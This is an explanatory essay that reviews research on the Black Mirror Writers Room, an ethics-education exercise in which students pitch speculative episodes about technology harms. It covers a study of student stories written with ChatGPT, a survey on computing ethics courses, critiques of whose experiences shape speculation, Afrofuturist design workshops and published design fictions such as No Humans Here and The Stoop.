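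*Ethics of Justice and Ethics of Care* (Kiani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study to a student evaluation of the Writers Room. Co-author Grover, one of the 12 instructors from the earlier interviews, taught the class. The study analysed three stories of around 1,000 words by each of 19 students. Students wrote the first story, about facial recognition, without using AI. They could use ChatGPT freely for the second, about humanoid robots, and wrote the third, about AI and jobs, after lessons on using ChatGPT for creative writing. The researchers coded the stories for principles of justice, such as universal rules and autonomy, and principles of care, such as emotion and vulnerability.

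When students could use ChatGPT however they liked, many handed in nearly identical plots, and the average story touched on fewer kinds of justice principle. The variety recovered after the lessons, but only to about where it had been without AI. The topic changed each time, so we can't tell how much of this was due to ChatGPT, and Kiani and colleagues say their design can't establish causes. Every student wrote fiction, so the study also can't show whether fiction teaches ethics better than an essay would.

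Students spent less time on their stories once they could use ChatGPT, but they were about as satisfied with them as before, even when many of the plots were nearly the same. This matters for judging the Writers Room because satisfaction with a story and enjoyment of a class, though not quite the same, can both stay high when students haven't thought very hard. A teacher whose groups want to use a chatbot could have them settle on the harm and the protagonist first.

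### What ethics courses seem to change

The largest study here concerns ethics courses in general. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, refined and tested a questionnaire that Padiyath, Mark Guzdial and Barbara Ericson had developed in an earlier paper. Teachers could give it before and after a course. The researchers surveyed people in the United States with an education in computer science through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. After removing anyone who failed an attention check, they had 474 responses in one round and 464 in another. The average age was 29, and more than half were undergraduates.

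Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6. In the second round, they also reported whether they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism, and 62% had. The table compares this group with the other respondents, after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were students. The differences in points are approximate conversions from the published coefficients.

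| What the statements measure | Example | Standardised coefficient | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability | I could effectively voice my views on ethical issues in a project | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| Belief that workplaces respond | Workplaces act on ethical concerns that employees raise | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Techno-solutionism | With enough resources, computing can solve any problem | 0.17 | 0.4 |
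| Valuing ethics training | Software engineers should learn about social impacts | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Valuing marginalised perspectives | Public software needs input from marginalised groups | 0.08 (not statistically significant) | 0.2 |

People who had taken a course were more confident that they could deal with ethical problems, but they also had more faith that technology could solve them. Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may reinforce the idea that ethical challenges are technical puzzles. They can't show that the courses caused these differences, because they surveyed people only once and didn't know what the courses had covered. People who already felt confident about ethics may have been more likely to take a course.

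The survey had no questions about the Writers Room, and none of its statements tests foresight, since someone can feel well informed about the impacts of software and still fail to predict what a particular app will do. The techno-solutionism result is nevertheless a useful warning for Light Mirror, where Fiesler pushes students to ask what the technologist could do. A group with the emergency-room episode might decide that the hospital just needs better data. That may be right, but the teacher should also ask whether an algorithm should make the decision at all.

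A direct test of the exercise wouldn't be very difficult. An instructor with two sections of the same course could have one pitch episodes while the other spends the same time discussing the same news stories. A few weeks later, both sections would predict the harms of a past product from a description of its launch, and graders who didn't know which section a student was in would check the predictions. They should count false alarms as well as correct predictions, since a student who had learned to expect disaster everywhere would otherwise score very well.

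## Who does the imagining, and uses outside the classroom

The most serious criticism of the Writers Room comes from Morgan Ames, who used it in courses on information and society at the University of California, Berkeley. She told Klassen and Fiesler that speculation is useful but that she is cautious about it. People "lean on their own experiences pretty heavily", she said, and don't consider a broader context unless someone prompts them very carefully. She had seen this as a user experience designer, when people imagining an ideal user to design for almost always came up with a middle-class white person.

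Choosing a protagonist is a similar task. Suppose a group of students who have never had trouble with the police picks facial recognition as its topic. They might pitch an episode about a department store that tracks a shopper from aisle to aisle. That is a real harm, but they may never think of a man jailed because the software matched his face to someone else's. They would then leave class believing they had thought through the dangers of facial recognition.

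The interviews partly support this criticism. Klassen and Fiesler asked the instructors directly about social justice themes, and some had noticed them, most often in stories about class. One group imagined a colony on Mars as a "privacy optimized society" that only the wealthy could afford. Gender came up several times, for example in an episode about stalking. But none of the episodes the instructors described involved race. The closest was probably one from Robin Brewer's class, in which predictive policing decides from birth whether someone will become a criminal, and the birth rate in marginalised communities falls. Most instructors also said they had few Black or Indigenous students or other students of colour.

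This is what we would expect if Ames is right, but the evidence is thin because we only have the episodes that instructors remembered. A lack of news stories is unlikely to be the explanation, because race and policing were constantly in the American news during the pandemic classes.

A more diverse class may not solve the problem on its own. Ames said that students from minority groups tend to hold back their views to avoid sticking out, and she discusses this with her students on the first day. Another instructor had a better experience with a group that included a non-binary student who had thought a great deal about unfairness and how to avoid harming others. He considered the group's work a particularly strong example. But a teacher can't rely on one student being willing to speak up. Having students write down ideas alone before they form groups, as Johnson-Matthews does, should help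 a little, because quieter students will already have their ideas on paper when the discussion starts.

### Changing the prompt

Klassen and Fiesler accept the criticism. They caution instructors against reinforcing stereotypes and suggest pairing the exercise with lessons from Sasha Costanza-Chock's 2020 book *Design Justice* about learning from and involving people different from the designer.

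Johnson-Matthews raises the issue before her students start writing. On a slide headed "Who has the advantage?", she points out that many *Black Mirror* protagonists are white and upper to middle class, while technology disproportionately harms people at the margins. She then shows news stories, including one about a facial recognition system that rejected a Black man's passport photo and another about the risks of flawed data for people with disabilities. The stories give students something to work from besides their own lives.

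The slide comes early, though, and the later instructions don't return to it. When students choose a protagonist, they only have to decide which fictional person could help illustrate the caution. One of the three sample pitches, "True View", is about class. Rich people can buy filters that change how they look in augmented reality, and a poorer woman sets out to destroy them with a virus. None of the three summaries mentions race. A teacher could repeat the question at the writing stage by asking each group who would suffer first from its technology, and what people in that position have already said about it.

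A different choice of episode might also help. "Black Museum", the last episode of the fourth season, centres on a Black woman, Nish. Bailey (2020), in *A radical reckoning*, describes it as a "rare, onscreen vision" of a white man held accountable for racist violence. Switching to other design fiction wouldn't necessarily give students a wider range of protagonists. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how computing researchers use imagined futures, quotes Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt's complaint that popular design fictions centre on the needs of affluent white people in wealthy countries.

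Students prompted to write about someone unlike themselves may write a caricature. In the worked example, Nadia is a nurse recovering from addiction. A group that knows nothing about recovery might make her weak-willed, and the harm caused by the advertising system would then seem to be her fault. Reading first-hand accounts by people in recovery might prevent this, but telling the group to include a more vulnerable character wouldn't.

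Class readings inspired the episode about the autistic job applicant, which is some reason to think that reading works. The students still had to imagine the interview, but the readings gave them a more reliable starting point than a general impression of autism.

### Changing who takes part

The other reply is to run the exercise with people the usual stories leave out. Shamika Klassen, who conducted the instructor interviews, took this approach in her research. Her dissertation, supervised by Fiesler, examined how Black women, femmes (people with a feminine gender expression) and non-binary people envision the future of technology. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Dr. Shamika Klassen*, she was the first Black person to receive a doctorate from the university's information science department and later became a user experience researcher at Google.

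Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026), in *Putting the "Black" in Black Mirror*, used the Writers Room in design workshops with Black women and femmes. They argue that both speculative fiction and the technology industry may neglect these groups' perspectives. The researchers present the participants' episode pitches as an anthology of design fiction, with themes of survival, resistance and re-imagined technology.

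The workshop pitches draw on Afrofuturism. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026), a paper about an AI storytelling programme for Black girls, describes Afrofuturism as a way of envisioning possible futures through a Black and Afrocentric lens. It gives the example of the film *Black Panther*, whose fictional country raises the question of what might have happened if Africa had never been colonised. The pitches also use counter-storytelling, in which people tell stories that challenge a dominant group's accounts of them.

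Afrofuturist speculation can go further than a Light Mirror discussion, which can stop at preventing harm. Klassen and colleagues report that their participants used it both to criticise existing systems and to imagine "liberatory alternatives". For example, a group that wants to prevent a harmful hiring system might propose an audit, while a group looking for an alternative might ask what a hiring system would do if applicants had designed it.

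The workshops are consistent with Ames's claim that people speculate from their own experience, and they make use of it. If people imagine the harms they know about, then inviting people who know about different harms should produce different stories, and these pitches are evidence that the exercise can draw such stories out. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the participants, because Klassen and colleagues worked with one community and interpreted the pitches through Afrofuturist design principles. A researcher with another framework might have picked out other themes. Comparing the results with those of a second group given the same prompts would make the cause clearer.

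The workshops also don't solve the problem for a teacher whose class is mostly white men. That teacher can't change the enrolment, and shouldn't expect the one Black student to speak for everyone who is absent. Showing a few published pitches alongside the *Black Mirror* episodes could give students a broader idea of whose story an episode can tell before they begin.

These workshops are part of a larger body of work outside university classrooms. Harrington and Dillahunt (2021) ran a remote design project of this kind, and wrote in *Eliciting Tech Futures Among Black Young Adults* that who gets to speculate about and design futures had become an important question in their field. *Black to the Future* (Klassen, Mendy and colleagues, 2024) is about designing Afrofuturist technology with Black women, femmes and non-binary people. *Scenarios in Computing Research* also cites a project with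 working-class residents of Detroit, and quotes researchers who found design fiction accessible to both designers and non-designers.

Computing students may one day build the products they write about, but residents at a community workshop who imagine what could go wrong with a city's new cameras probably have no say over the contract. The organiser therefore needs to find someone who does and get that person to read the pitches or, better, to attend. Otherwise the city can buy the cameras without considering the harms the residents foresaw.

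### Fiction in place of a research paper

Fiesler and her colleagues also write design fiction themselves and publish it in academic journals.

*No Humans Here* (Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer, 2022) takes the form of a memo from an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people at an American university. In the story, a county health department asks a machine learning expert, Dr. Smith, to find COVID-19 hotspots early in the pandemic. Each week, Dr. Smith's lab collects posts from RoundHere, a neighbourhood social network, and runs them through a classifier to find posts about symptoms and diagnoses. The classifier works, and the county uses the results for over a year to decide where to send its limited resources.

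The lab hasn't asked the board to review the study. Under federal rules, research involves a human subject if the researcher interacts with a living person or obtains identifiable private information about one. Dr. Smith's team never contacts anyone and treats the posts as public, so it decides the study has no human subjects.

The trouble begins with ordinary academic decisions. A master's student uses the same data to predict people's undisclosed traits and emotional states. A journal asks the lab to publish its dataset, which is good practice in the field, and the lab includes the student's labels. A student at another university turns the data into a map of predicted political affiliation, partly to get attention while applying for jobs. Someone else adds predictions about race, sexual orientation and mental health. Users of the message board 8chan then match RoundHere usernames to profiles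 on other sites and expose many people's identities. Some businesses refuse to serve neighbourhoods with high predicted infection rates.

Until the 8chan users arrive, no one in this chain needs to want the final outcome. The story also shows why it matters to name a harm precisely. The health department needed to know which neighbourhoods were struggling, but it didn't need usernames. If the lab had published only neighbourhood totals, the 8chan users would have had no accounts to trace, but businesses could still have turned people away based on their neighbourhood. If a student proposed "better privacy" as the Light Mirror, that would prevent the tracing but not the discrimination by businesses.

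Pater and colleagues want to show that a project isn't necessarily ethical just because a board decides it is exempt or isn't human subjects research. Their fictional board has to assess the study as if Dr. Smith had submitted it in advance, and lists the later events only for transparency. They also ask whether researchers could imagine such consequences themselves, given that the three of them managed to invent these. They understate the difficulty a little, because they knew their story had to end badly and could work backwards, whereas Dr. Smith would have had to pick out this chain of events from many that led nowhere. Still, someone planning to release usernames with predicted sexual orientations could foresee that strangers might look those people up, even without guessing which website the strangers would use.

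In the story, the lab meets several times before the project starts, mainly to refine its research questions and analysis. Some RoundHere users learn that they are in the dataset only when journalists contact them. The lab could have asked a few users beforehand how they would feel about being included.

Klassen and Fiesler (2022) instead imagine a good outcome in *The Stoop*, a fictional study of a successful social media platform that a Black woman created and a predominantly Black team designed and developed. They started from research on Black Twitter, a community of Black people on a platform neither created by nor meant for them. The fictional platform deals in advance with harassment, content moderation and the appropriation of Black users' work, and its design centres on their experiences and preferences.

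It is in effect a full-length Light Mirror. Students can just write that the company should listen to its users, but a paper about a successful platform has to describe how the platform works. Klassen also worked with Black female designers on speculative artefacts, and *Shamika Klassen* (Klassen, 2024) shows The Stoop as an app on a phone. With a mock-up, a designer can ask a potential user what is missing.

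*The Stoop* is better as a source of design ideas than as evidence that they would work, because its authors decided that the platform would succeed. A teacher could ask students to test the platform's design by looking for conflicts between the platform's goals. For instance, a feature that makes it harder for outsiders to copy a joke might also make it harder for a user's appeal for help to spread.

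### The ethical speculation project

In 2021 Fiesler began a five-year project called "Scaffolding Ethical Speculation in Technology Design", with a grant from the US National Science Foundation's CAREER programme for early-career academics. CU Boulder gives the amount as $549,513, and the grant was due to end in August 2026.

The plan had four phases. In the first two, Fiesler would look for patterns in past technology controversies and speculate about future harms, focusing particularly on marginalised communities. In the last two, she would teach students to do speculative design in groups, then work with them to develop and evaluate a toolkit meant to help designers anticipate problems before releasing a product. She also promised classifications of past controversies and speculative harms, and an account of how marginalised groups' perceptions of harm differ.

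Fiesler chose controversies partly because companies fear bad publicity. She acknowledged that media coverage can't account for every type of harm, and gave this as a reason to work directly with groups that the media and the technology industry underrepresent. A classification based only on news stories would leave out whatever journalists had missed. Designers who used it as a checklist would repeat the omission, much as a class repeats the omissions of *Black Mirror* when it copies the show's protagonists.

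A toolkit could also become a substitute for talking to people. Giving designers a list of pitfalls costs a company less than hiring a more varied team or paying members of the public for their time. Fiesler told CU Boulder that changing who is in the room is "only part of the solution", but a good step. The toolkit would fit that view best if it included guidance on when designers need to ask someone outside the team.

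Fiesler's curriculum vitae, updated in January 2024, lists only one publication under the grant, the study of 12 instructors, which Mozilla, Omidyar Network and other funders also supported. Different awards funded *No Humans Here*, according to the National Science Foundation's record of the paper. The foundation terminated one of Fiesler's three grants in April 2025, but Miller and Zimmer (2025) described that grant in the *New York Times* as supporting her research on AI literacy. Of the work published since the 2024 list, the 2026 workshops come closest to the second phase of the plan, because Black women and femmes did the speculating themselves.
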